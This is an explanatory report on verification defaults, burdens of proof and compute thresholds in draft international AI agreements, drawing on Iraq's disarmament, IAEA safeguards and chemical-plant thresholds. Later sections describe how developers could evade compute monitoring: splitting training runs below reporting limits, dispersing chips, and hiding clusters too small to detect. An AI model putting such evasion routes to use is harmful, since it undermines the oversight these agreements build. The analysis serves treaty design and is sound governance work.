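# Verification defaults and conditional triggers in international agreements on AI compute and model evaluation

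## What verification defaults and conditional triggers are

International agreements on weapons, and the proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that borrow from them, have to specify what happens when nobody has proved anything. A verification default is what an agreement requires when no one has made a request, taken a vote or produced evidence. A conditional trigger is an event or a measured value that starts, ends or changes an obligation. Small differences in wording can greatly change what a clause requires. Suppose two states agree to limit the training of AI models and need a clause about data centres. They could write "The data centre may operate unless a violation is shown" or "The data centre may operate only while compliance is verified."

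Suppose the monitoring equipment at one data centre fails for nine days, and the operator blames a power fault. There is no sign that the chips did forbidden work during that time, but nobody can prove that they didn't. What happens next depends on the agreement's default. Under "unless a violation is shown", the data centre keeps running, and a suspicious state has to find evidence of a violation. Under "only while compliance is verified", the data centre stops, and the operator has to find evidence that it complied.

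The wording also changes who gains from confusion. If a data centre may operate "unless a violation is shown", an operator who wants to cheat can benefit from losing records. If it may operate "only while compliance is verified", a rival state can harm even an honest operator by delaying inspectors or disputing their report. The better clause depends on whether it is worse to let a secret training run continue or to idle a data centre whose operator complied.

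With AI, the gap in the evidence could last much longer than nine days. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Taken literally, a rule that lets data centres run "only while compliance is verified" would then close every covered site on the first day, while one that lets them run "unless a violation is shown" would leave them all open, with nobody well placed to show a violation. The rating rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that the rules must cover secret military uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,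 are more hopeful about the near term because they count on inspectors having continuing physical access to the chips. Aaron Scher is an author of both works, so the difference may come more from the assumptions than from disagreement about the technology.

### The draft agreements and their status

Researchers wrote the detailed AI texts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty of fourteen articles that draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would ban AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computation. States would report their own large concentrations of advanced chips, but on inspections they would promise only to negotiate in good faith about letting independent evaluators in. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, offered the draft as a template for governments.

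The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a 2024 article in *Time*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) later developed it into a list of recommended provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, but did not draft treaty articles. AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test AI models, would set a computing threshold and oversee audits of any model above it. States would have to pause a model's development if the institutes found its risk unacceptable.

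The fullest text is the agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This report calls it the MIRI draft. Its fifteen articles aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and monitor training. Scher and colleagues call the text an "illustrative example", describe its numerical limits on training and chip clusters as guesses, and say the political will for it does not yet exist. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* still presented it as a proposal that states might approach in stages, through joint commitments and limited transparency.

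Binding treaties on AI exist, but they cover other matters. Scholefield and colleagues identify the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish that intergovernmental organisation. The signing alone does not show that the organisation has the power to inspect anything. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, got its statute in 1956 and a wider mandate only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

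In November 2026 Canada joined a non-binding, France-led declaration on sharing information about AI risks and warning of serious incidents (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Robert Trager, a co-author of the Oxford-led verification study, gave the most recent assessment in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. He calls American and Chinese efforts to cooperate on AI safety weak and sees little hope, for now, of a binding treaty between them on the pace of AI development (Trager 2026, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek reprint). It is therefore very unlikely that any binding international agreement with inspections of AI computing was in force at that point.

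### The terms

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the member states of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Some verification needs no cooperation from the inspected state because it relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools. The MIRI draft explicitly includes cyber and signals intelligence among them. These tools can give a rough picture of another state's data centres and power supply, but they cannot reliably show what the chips are computing, so AI proposals rely heavily on the inspected state's cooperation.

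That cooperation usually starts with a declaration, a state's own report of the sites, equipment or activities that the agreement covers. A declaration gives inspectors a finite list of claims to check. Routine inspections of declared sites are part of the default because they require no accusation. A challenge inspection requires a trigger, since it takes place only when a state suspects another of a violation and requests it. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections.

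The burden of proof is the duty to show compliance or violation, and to bear the consequence of failing to do so. It can be much heavier for one side than for the other. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, while proving that it lacks the capability may take a lot of evidence of several kinds.

A presumption is a conclusion that holds under an agreement until someone rebuts it. Article II of the MIRI draft contains a strong one. The draft forbids states even to seek to develop superintelligence, but seeking is a matter of intent, which Harack and colleagues treat as something no verification system can check. Scher and colleagues therefore have the draft presume the intent. If AI development exceeds the draft's limits and the Coalition Technical Body has not explicitly authorised it, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating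 artificial superintelligence". An accuser then has to establish two observable facts, the breach of the limit and the missing authorisation, but does not have to prove the forbidden purpose. The clause offers no means of rebuttal, even to a state that exceeded the limit by accident or while training a harmless medical model.

Triggers can be measured values (a training run passes a set size), events (a state asks for an inspection) or dates. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines triggers that would loosen an agreement. It defines a relaxation condition as one that raises the permitted amount of training computation, and a termination condition as the special case that ends the agreement permanently. Finke wants these conditions to be unambiguous and to track the real level of risk, but finds that the two aims generally conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed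 expiry date has arrived, but the date may have nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Expert agreement that the danger has fallen tracks risk more closely, but states could argue for years about whether the experts agree.

A waiver is a clause that lifts an obligation under stated conditions. Under the MIRI draft, for example, the Coalition Technical Body could authorise certain specialised training runs, such as those for narrow medical purposes. The general limit would stay the same for everyone else.

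The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it processes information. This covers the first large-scale training and all later fine-tuning, but not the ordinary use of a finished model. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the number of calculations a training run uses. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

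Time connects the two units. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents, running at half its peak speed, performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, it would need roughly 23 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which the MIRI draft prohibits training. Inspectors can count the chips to work out how quickly a state could cross the limit, but they need to know what the chips were doing to determine whether it has.

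A compute threshold also needs a rule for counting operations. Both drafts start their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, whereas Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. A developer that trains mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, as is now common, could therefore argue that hardly any of its work counts under Miotti's 2023 definition.

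A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing a test's prompts can significantly change the results, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous capability. An evaluation that finds no dangerous capabilities is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model has none.

### Five questions to ask of a clause

Clauses on verification vary a lot in length and style, but the same five questions bring out how any of them works.

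1. **Who must show something?** In the invented rule, this is either the suspicious state or the operator of the data centre.
2. **What counts as showing it?** A satellite photograph might be enough, or the clause might demand records that both sides trust. A strict standard favours whoever does not carry the burden of proof.
3. **What happens in doubt?** The answer is the verification default. Drafters sometimes leave it out, and then the states have to argue about it in the middle of a crisis.
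4. **Who can decide otherwise, and by what vote?** A unanimity rule protects the default, whatever the default is, because a single member can keep it in place.
5. **By when?** The MIRI draft gives a state five days to answer an inquiry about a dispute, according to MIRI. Against a training run of 23 days, that leaves time to step in. A deadline of ninety days would expire long after the run had finished.

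In Miotti, a future international agency may lift the ban if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency must both produce the evidence and judge it, and the text doesn't define "compelling". If there is doubt, the ban stays. It is less clear who decides, because the article on lifting the ban contains no voting rule, another article has the member states review the same threshold every year, and the agency will exist only if the promised negotiations succeed. There is also no deadline, so the ban could last indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

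The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is unclear about what should happen when evaluators can't tell whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that AI Safety Institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and that states pause development if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. If an institute has tested a model for months and still doesn't know, it is not convinced that the model is safe, so on one reading the developer should not continue. But it has not determined that the model is dangerous either, so no state has a duty to stop the work. This ambiguity is forgivable in a list of recommendations, but in a treaty it would put both versions of the data-centre rule into force at once.

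## Who has to prove compliance

Deciding whether to stop a data centre whose compliance is in doubt involves weighing two possible losses by their probability. Let L_false be the loss from stopping a compliant site (a false alarm), L_miss the loss from letting a site train a forbidden model (a missed violation), and p the probability that the operator is violating the agreement.

Stopping the site is a mistake only if the operator is honest, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × L_false. The expected cost of letting the site run is p × L_miss. Stopping is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, and a line of algebra turns that into a threshold:

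p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a false alarm and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and inspectors should act only if a violation is more likely than not. If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/100.

Suppose everyone put the chance of a violation at 5% before the nine-day monitoring failure, and the failure provides no evidence either way. If a false alarm and a missed violation are equally harmful, the data centre keeps running. If a missed violation is 99 times as harmful, it stops. In practice, the two states would disagree about both the probability and the losses, since the operator's government bears the losses from false alarms while its rival fears missed violations. A default avoids that argument during a dispute because the drafters have already made a rough estimate of the threshold for a whole class of cases.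 They put the burden of proof on the accuser if the threshold is high and on the operator if it is low.

A low threshold produces many false alarms, though. If inspectors stop every data centre that has a 1% chance of violating the agreement, they stop 99 compliant ones for each one in violation. That may be tolerable if a stop lasts a few days. But L_false depends on the response as well as on the activity, and if the response is an air strike, a false alarm could start a war. So an agreement probably needs a low standard of proof for pausing a training run and a much higher one for using force.

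Scher and colleagues make this argument from unequal losses without putting a number on the ratio. They set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and because they think setting the limits too high would do massive harm. They add that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. This is a good argument for a cautious limit, but it doesn't settle what to do about a particular suspected data centre, because the chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic is different from the chance that the data centre is building it.

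The calculation also changes if violators are more likely than honest operators to fail to produce evidence. Suppose 90% of violators would fail to produce their records, but only 10% of honest operators would. If the initial chance of a violation is 5%, it rises to about 32% once an operator fails to produce them, by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence). But if 60% of honest operators would fail too, because power faults are common or the records contain trade secrets, it rises to only about 7%. Putting the burden of proof on the operator therefore works well where honest operators can usually meet it.

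### Iraq and the weapons nobody saw destroyed

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. The embargo on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. By default the embargo stayed in place, and any permanent member of the Council could block the agreement needed to end it.

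The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, described the country's chemical programme in its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004). Iraq at first kept chemical weapons, their ingredients and related equipment, and made false declarations to the UN. Later in 1991, it destroyed its undeclared stockpile without supervision. Supervised destruction would have exposed the false declarations, which may be why Iraq avoided it.

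This later left Iraq with very little evidence to show. Inspectors who watch a shell being destroyed can subtract it from a count that both sides accept, but a government that destroys the shell alone has only debris, its own records and its word. Charles Duelfer, the adviser who led the search, told the US Senate that the regime had been careful not to keep written records (PBS, 2004). Iraq's word also had little credibility by then. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, and outsiders learned of it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect over a family dispute. UN inspectors dismantled a great deal between 1991 and 1998 but could never verify the claim that everything was gone.

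In November 2002, Resolution 1441 declared Iraq in material breach and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had to submit an accurate and complete declaration within thirty days and give inspectors immediate access. False statements or omissions, combined with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further breach. Iraq delivered the declaration in December and denied having prohibited weapons. The denial was essentially true, according to the Survey Group's later findings, but Iraq could not prove it, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

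American intelligence agencies had concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Coe and Vaynman write that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, and that analysts did not expect to find direct evidence because Iraq was skilled at concealment. The reasoning has some merit, because finding nothing is only weak evidence of compliance when a state hides things well. But it meant that Iraq could hardly reduce the suspicion, however many searches found nothing, while getting caught would confirm it.

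The Survey Group had advantages that no UN inspector had, including an occupying army and the regime's captured officials, but even it could not prove with certainty that Iraq had complied. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical munitions after 1991, although it judged that Saddam meant to restart the programme once sanctions ended. It investigated 11 major depots with possible links to chemical weapons and found no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, the depot with the strongest link. Iraq's stock of conventional munitions was too large to examine in full, so the searchers concentrated on the most likely sites. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Duelfer told senators that he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, though he judged that none existed.

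Iraq was partly to blame for its difficulty in proving compliance, because it had lied and had got rid of the best evidence. The more general fault was that nobody had settled what Iraq could offer as proof once the weapons no longer existed. The same failure of proof also served to justify steadily harsher responses, from an embargo to an invasion, while the harm that a wrong judgment could do grew enormously.

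### Correct and complete declarations

A state without nuclear weapons that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether the declaration is correct and complete. The declaration is correct if the listed material is present in the stated amounts and used as stated. It is complete if the state has left nothing off the list.

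Inspectors can check correctness at a finite number of places. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared facilities under IAEA monitoring and cite the agency's figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Those cameras don't cover undeclared facilities. Before the Gulf War, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme while it was under IAEA safeguards. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. The agency can also use satellite images and intelligence from its members and, in rare cases, ask for a special inspection.

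Under this system the state must declare its material, keep accounts, admit inspectors and explain discrepancies, while the agency must search and draw the conclusion. For a state that has accepted the wider access, the agency looks for signs of diverted or undeclared material. If it has searched enough and found none, it concludes that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and it reviews that conclusion every year. An honest state can hope to get this conclusion because it doesn't require proof that no diverted or undeclared material exists.

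AI verification has the same two parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task covers both known data centres, where the declared jobs should account for all the computing done, and hidden ones. Power meters could help estimate the total at a known site, but inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence to find hidden ones.

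For AI, the completeness of a declaration seems harder to verify than its correctness. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it is unclear whether they could find one of 1,000. On the assumptions used earlier, a site of 1,000 could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 23 days, so a state could correctly declare its other sites and still break the agreement at an undeclared one.

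### What a state reveals by proving its innocence

A state that is complying with an agreement may still refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal between them requires monitoring that is likely enough to catch cheating but doesn't reveal so much else that the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal.

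The first requirement is a condition on τ, the probability that the monitor detects an attempt to arm. Let λ be the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, G the gain to the cheater if it succeeds (compared with being caught and punished), and S the value that the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the cheater can lose. If arming itself costs next to nothing, their condition reduces to:

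[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The deal ends if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the monitor detects it. The right side is the expected gain. Take S = 10 and G = 50, in arbitrary units. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the monitor must detect failed attempts at least 44% of the time. If the chance of success is 15%, the minimum rises to 71%. Other states therefore have to watch a state more closely when it could reach the forbidden result faster.

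The second requirement limits openness, because inspectors may learn where an army is weak or how a ruler protects himself. If inspections revealed only compliance, there would be no such limit, and in the model some deal would always be possible. No deal works when detecting cheating requires more openness than is safe.

Iraq had this problem too. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had reason to enter them, but he also lived there. His Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence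 of hidden weapons. In the earlier calculation, this amounts to assuming that only a violator would refuse, but Saddam would probably have refused even if he were innocent.

A state can refuse inspections without having a violation to hide. In 1932, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might reveal how far British stocks of war material had dwindled.

Putting the burden of proof on the operator might ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy at sites that hold few other secrets. A commercial data centre operator that has to prove compliance can choose the least revealing way to do so, and has a reason to install good monitoring before anyone asks. An accuser that has to prove a violation will want to inspect everything.

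A rule that treats refusal as guilt probably makes matters worse at a military or intelligence data centre, because the secrets are as valuable as before but the state now faces a penalty for keeping them. Coe and Vaynman assume in their main model that monitors never raise false alarms, but they note that more frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished. The rule would produce such a false alarm whenever a compliant state refused in order to protect unrelated secrets. Baker and colleagues mention that states could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, but also that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option seems better for sensitive sites, because it lets the other parties respond to the refusal without claiming to know the reason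 for it.

A trusted third party could also ease the problem by entering the site and reporting only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman raise this possibility but warn that both sides must trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep rival spies out. The MIRI draft mostly gives up this advantage, because Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, so anything either state shows the monitor also reaches its main rival. The draft does allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites and requires inspectors on challenge inspections to pass on only pertinent information.

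### The case against demanding proof of a negative

To prove that it has no forbidden weapons or chips, a state has to rule out every place where they could be. One unsearched depot leaves room for doubt, and a hostile judge can always name another. Demanding such proof can also remove the reason to comply, because a government that expects sanctions whether or not it disarms has nothing to gain by giving up its weapons.

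Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, two political scientists, hold that inspections could never have proved the negative in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman disagree. They argue that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible facility continuously for far less than the cost of a war, and cite the Survey Group as a demonstration. They are probably right about the cost. But the Survey Group worked after the regime had fallen, when Saddam had no security left to protect, and its final judgement still left some questions open. Its work shows that very wide access can produce well-founded confidence, but not that a government still in power could have granted that access and survived, which Coe and Vaynman themselves doubt.

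There are also good reasons to put the burden of proof on the suspected state. It usually holds the best evidence, and if missing a violation would be catastrophic, waiting for an accuser to find proof may take too long. Treaty drafters can meet part of this concern without demanding the impossible by requiring acts that a state can perform and document at the time, such as declaring an item, keeping a log, or inviting a witness before destroying anything. Had Iraq followed such a rule in 1991, much of the later argument would have been about records. The MIRI draft applies this approach to worn-out hardware by counting broken chips as working until the Technical Body has certified their destruction.

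### Presumptions in the MIRI draft

The burden of proof in the MIRI draft's trade rules (Article VI) depends on what a state wants to sell and to whom. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties or within a party's own territory. It presumes denial for sales of chips or chip-making equipment to buyers outside the agreement. Sales of chip-making equipment between parties have no presumption of approval and need a consensus of the Executive Council, which must assess the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

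The unequal-loss rule explains this pattern fairly well. Chips sold to a party stay under monitoring and usually last only a few years, so one bad approval does limited damage. Chip-making equipment could keep supplying a state with chips for many years after it left the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws. Chips sold to an outsider are not monitored at all. Scher and colleagues also want the difference in treatment between parties and outsiders to give states a reason to join.

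Article V requires fourteen days' notice of a planned transfer, and the Technical Body must approve it before it goes ahead, with an exception for emergencies. If the Technical Body doesn't respond, the chips stay where they are, because the presumption of approval guides its decision but doesn't replace it. To reverse this default, drafters would have to add that the transfer may proceed unless the Technical Body objects within the fourteen days.

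Article IV has a similar gap. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP normally need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can withhold it. Waivers for specialised training may carry a presumption of approval "from the CTB", the Technical Body that issues them. The article does not specify whether the two inspectors must still sign. If they must, either could block a run that the Technical Body presumes acceptable.

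Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. This presumption is much more severe because it can help justify "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Article XII permits these actions where there is credible evidence of activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. An accuser with good evidence of an unauthorised run above 10²⁴ FLOP could rely on Article II's presumption instead of proving the aim. The draft requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the Executive Council reviews each action. An accused state can also offer an explanation under the dispute procedure, but Article II gives it no way to rebut the presumption.

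The presumption is defensible for pausing a training run. An honest developer loses some time to a mistaken pause, and could have asked for authorisation first. A mistaken strike on another state's data centre could kill a great many people, so a violation should be far more probable before anyone orders a strike. The draft applies the same presumption in both cases. It would be safer to confine the presumption to pauses and inspections, and to require separate evidence of a run's purpose before any use of force.

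## Thresholds that switch oversight on

The presumption in Article II of the MIRI draft applies only to AI development beyond the draft's limits, so the burden of proof shifts when the number of operations exceeds a set threshold. Numerical limits are common in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that numbers prevent disputes over vaguer wording. A numerical limit can still fail if a state exceeds it while reporting compliance, or if the danger grows while the limit stays the same.

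### Small quantities of nuclear material

Many states without nuclear weapons have hardly any nuclear material to inspect. Since 1974 the IAEA has offered them a small quantities protocol, an addition to the standard safeguards agreement that holds most of the detailed procedures "in abeyance" while the state stays below set limits. *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists these limits, including 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium and 1 kilogram of "special fissionable material", which covers plutonium and enriched uranium.

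A formula adjusts the one-kilogram limit to the danger of the material. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and less enriched uranium at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. A state therefore reaches the limit with about 1.1 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment, 5 kilograms at 20%, or 80 kilograms at the 5% typical of reactor fuel.

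Under the original protocol, a state below the limits did not have to give the IAEA an initial report of its material, and the IAEA could not inspect the state. The agency therefore had to take the state's word that it still qualified for the exemption. The exemption also ended late, because a state could plan and build a reactor under it and had to notify the agency only six months before bringing in nuclear material.

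In 2005 the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, gave its Board of Governors a choice between abolishing the protocols and tightening them. According to UNIDIR, the agency preferred abolition, but the Board chose to tighten them. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (IAEA, 2006) sets out the revised terms. States must report their material, and the agency can make ad hoc visits to check the report and, in some circumstances, carry out special inspections. Routine inspections stay suspended until a state decides to build a nuclear facility, at which point the exemption ends.

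The Board could change the standard text, but it needed a state's agreement to change that state's protocol once it was in force. The IAEA counted 76 such protocols in 2005. In 2024, 15 states still had the original version. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, among states with safeguards, these were the only ones for which the agency could not draw a conclusion that year.

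Saudi Arabia obtained its protocol in 2005, a few months before the revision. The Board approved it despite misgivings, and the Saudis resisted Western pressure to accept some form of monitoring, according to Fox News' *IAEA exempts Saudis from nuke inspections*. In September 2023 the Saudi energy minister announced that the kingdom would give up the protocol. A small research reactor in Riyadh was nearly complete by then, and putting nuclear material into it would have ended the exemption anyway, according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023). The kingdom made its formal request in July 2024, VOA reported, and UNIDIR dates the change to November 2024.

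Saudi Arabia has crossed the threshold for full safeguards, which brought routine inspections, mainly of the sites it declares, but did little to help inspectors find anything it hasn't declared. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation deal with the United States that would let it enrich uranium (The Straits Times, *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*). The deal still needed approval from American lawmakers in November 2026. It doesn't require the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. Under the accompanying inspection text, inspectors could go anywhere on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there, but could not make snap visits elsewhere (The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear watchdog chief*).

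### Two thresholds for chemical plants

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets industry make them, but requires states to declare plants above one annual tonnage and accept routine inspections above a higher one. Its verification annex sets these figures:

| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
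| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Amiton and PFIB, both highly toxic | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Other Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol (used to make mustard gas) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Nerve agents and mustard gas itself, in Schedule 1, fall under far tighter rules.

The lower threshold provides some of what the original small quantities protocol lacked. Inspectors learn that a plant exists before it is large enough to inspect, and an owner who wants to hide a big plant has to omit it from a declaration, which is itself a violation. But the declaration threshold applies to each plant separately, so a company that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year at each of two plants has nothing to declare, although it makes 58 tonnes in all.

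### The tiers of the MIRI draft

Below 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft lets anyone train a model without telling the Coalition Technical Body. Scher and colleagues say models trained at about this scale with current algorithms have so far appeared harmless.

A state must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. The Technical Body's staff examine the data under supervision, and the Technical Body may refuse the run if they don't get enough access. The run also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The inspectors may not take storage devices or data away with them.

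The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the Technical Body has granted an exception. Some existing models exceeded this limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Existing models need a separate rule because many are already available for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and prohibits it above 10²³ FLOP. A developer could still adapt DeepSeek-V3 using up to about 3% of its original training compute, but could not retrain it on a large scale.

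The draft's limits apply to individual training runs, and Articles II and IV contain no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could split its work into a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each too small to report, and reach 9 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Inspectors might well treat the series as a single run, since the definition covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, but it would be safer to add an explicit rule that successive runs count together.

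Miotti's treaty sets its ban at the same figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, but would prohibit possessing and using systems above it as well as developing them. States would therefore have to withdraw existing models that exceeded the limit. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow national safeguards, but would not need approval from foreign inspectors.

Nobody has a settled basis for choosing these thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in several 2025 proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues set their ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, while Aguirre sets his at 10²⁷. Miotti, writing with several co-authors, had also moved to 10²⁷ by then, a thousand times the limit in his 2023 treaty.

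### Counting chips as well as operations

A limit on training is useful only if inspectors know a run is taking place. Article V of the MIRI draft therefore also sets a hardware threshold. It covers any set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents if the chips share a site, have fast enough links between machines, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross this threshold by accident.

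Each state has 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find its covered chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers. The state must update it at least every 90 days.

The revised small quantities protocol uses a similar early trigger, the decision to build a reactor. That decision comes before any nuclear material arrives, just as a cluster exists before anyone trains a forbidden model on it. In both cases, oversight can start while there is still time to prevent misuse.

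The size of the cluster limit follows from how fast the chips can work. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), twice its 16-bit speed. Sixteen of them at 50% utilisation perform:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At the assumed processing rate, a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would take about 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

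The post-training limit is less well protected. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone with a downloaded model and half a million dollars of hardware could break that limit without owning a cluster that has to be declared.

Article V forbids states from splitting up, concealing or reassigning chips to bring a cluster below the threshold, and from rotating small sets of chips between sites to defeat monitoring. A company with 160 H100s could not spread them over ten offices to escape the register. But if the company claimed a commercial reason for the move, inspectors would have to show its real purpose. A simpler rule would count all the chips under one owner's control, whatever the reason for their location.

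Finding small clusters is much harder than defining them. Like Scher and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, because satellite images can show the large cooling equipment of a data centre that size. At 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the installation fits into a 12-metre container. Their figure for satellites rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but there is still a very large gap between the clusters an agreement can define and those that can be reliably found. On the assumptions above, a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

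Below that size, the 16-chip rule depends largely on sales records, whistleblowers and honestly kept registers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest but might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors can enforce a well-drafted ban on splitting clusters once they find the chips.

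### How efficiency wears a threshold down

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If N is the number of H100-equivalents that would give the same protection after t years as 16 give today, then:

N = 16 / 3ᵗ

The limit would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year and 2 chips after two years. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 can do now.

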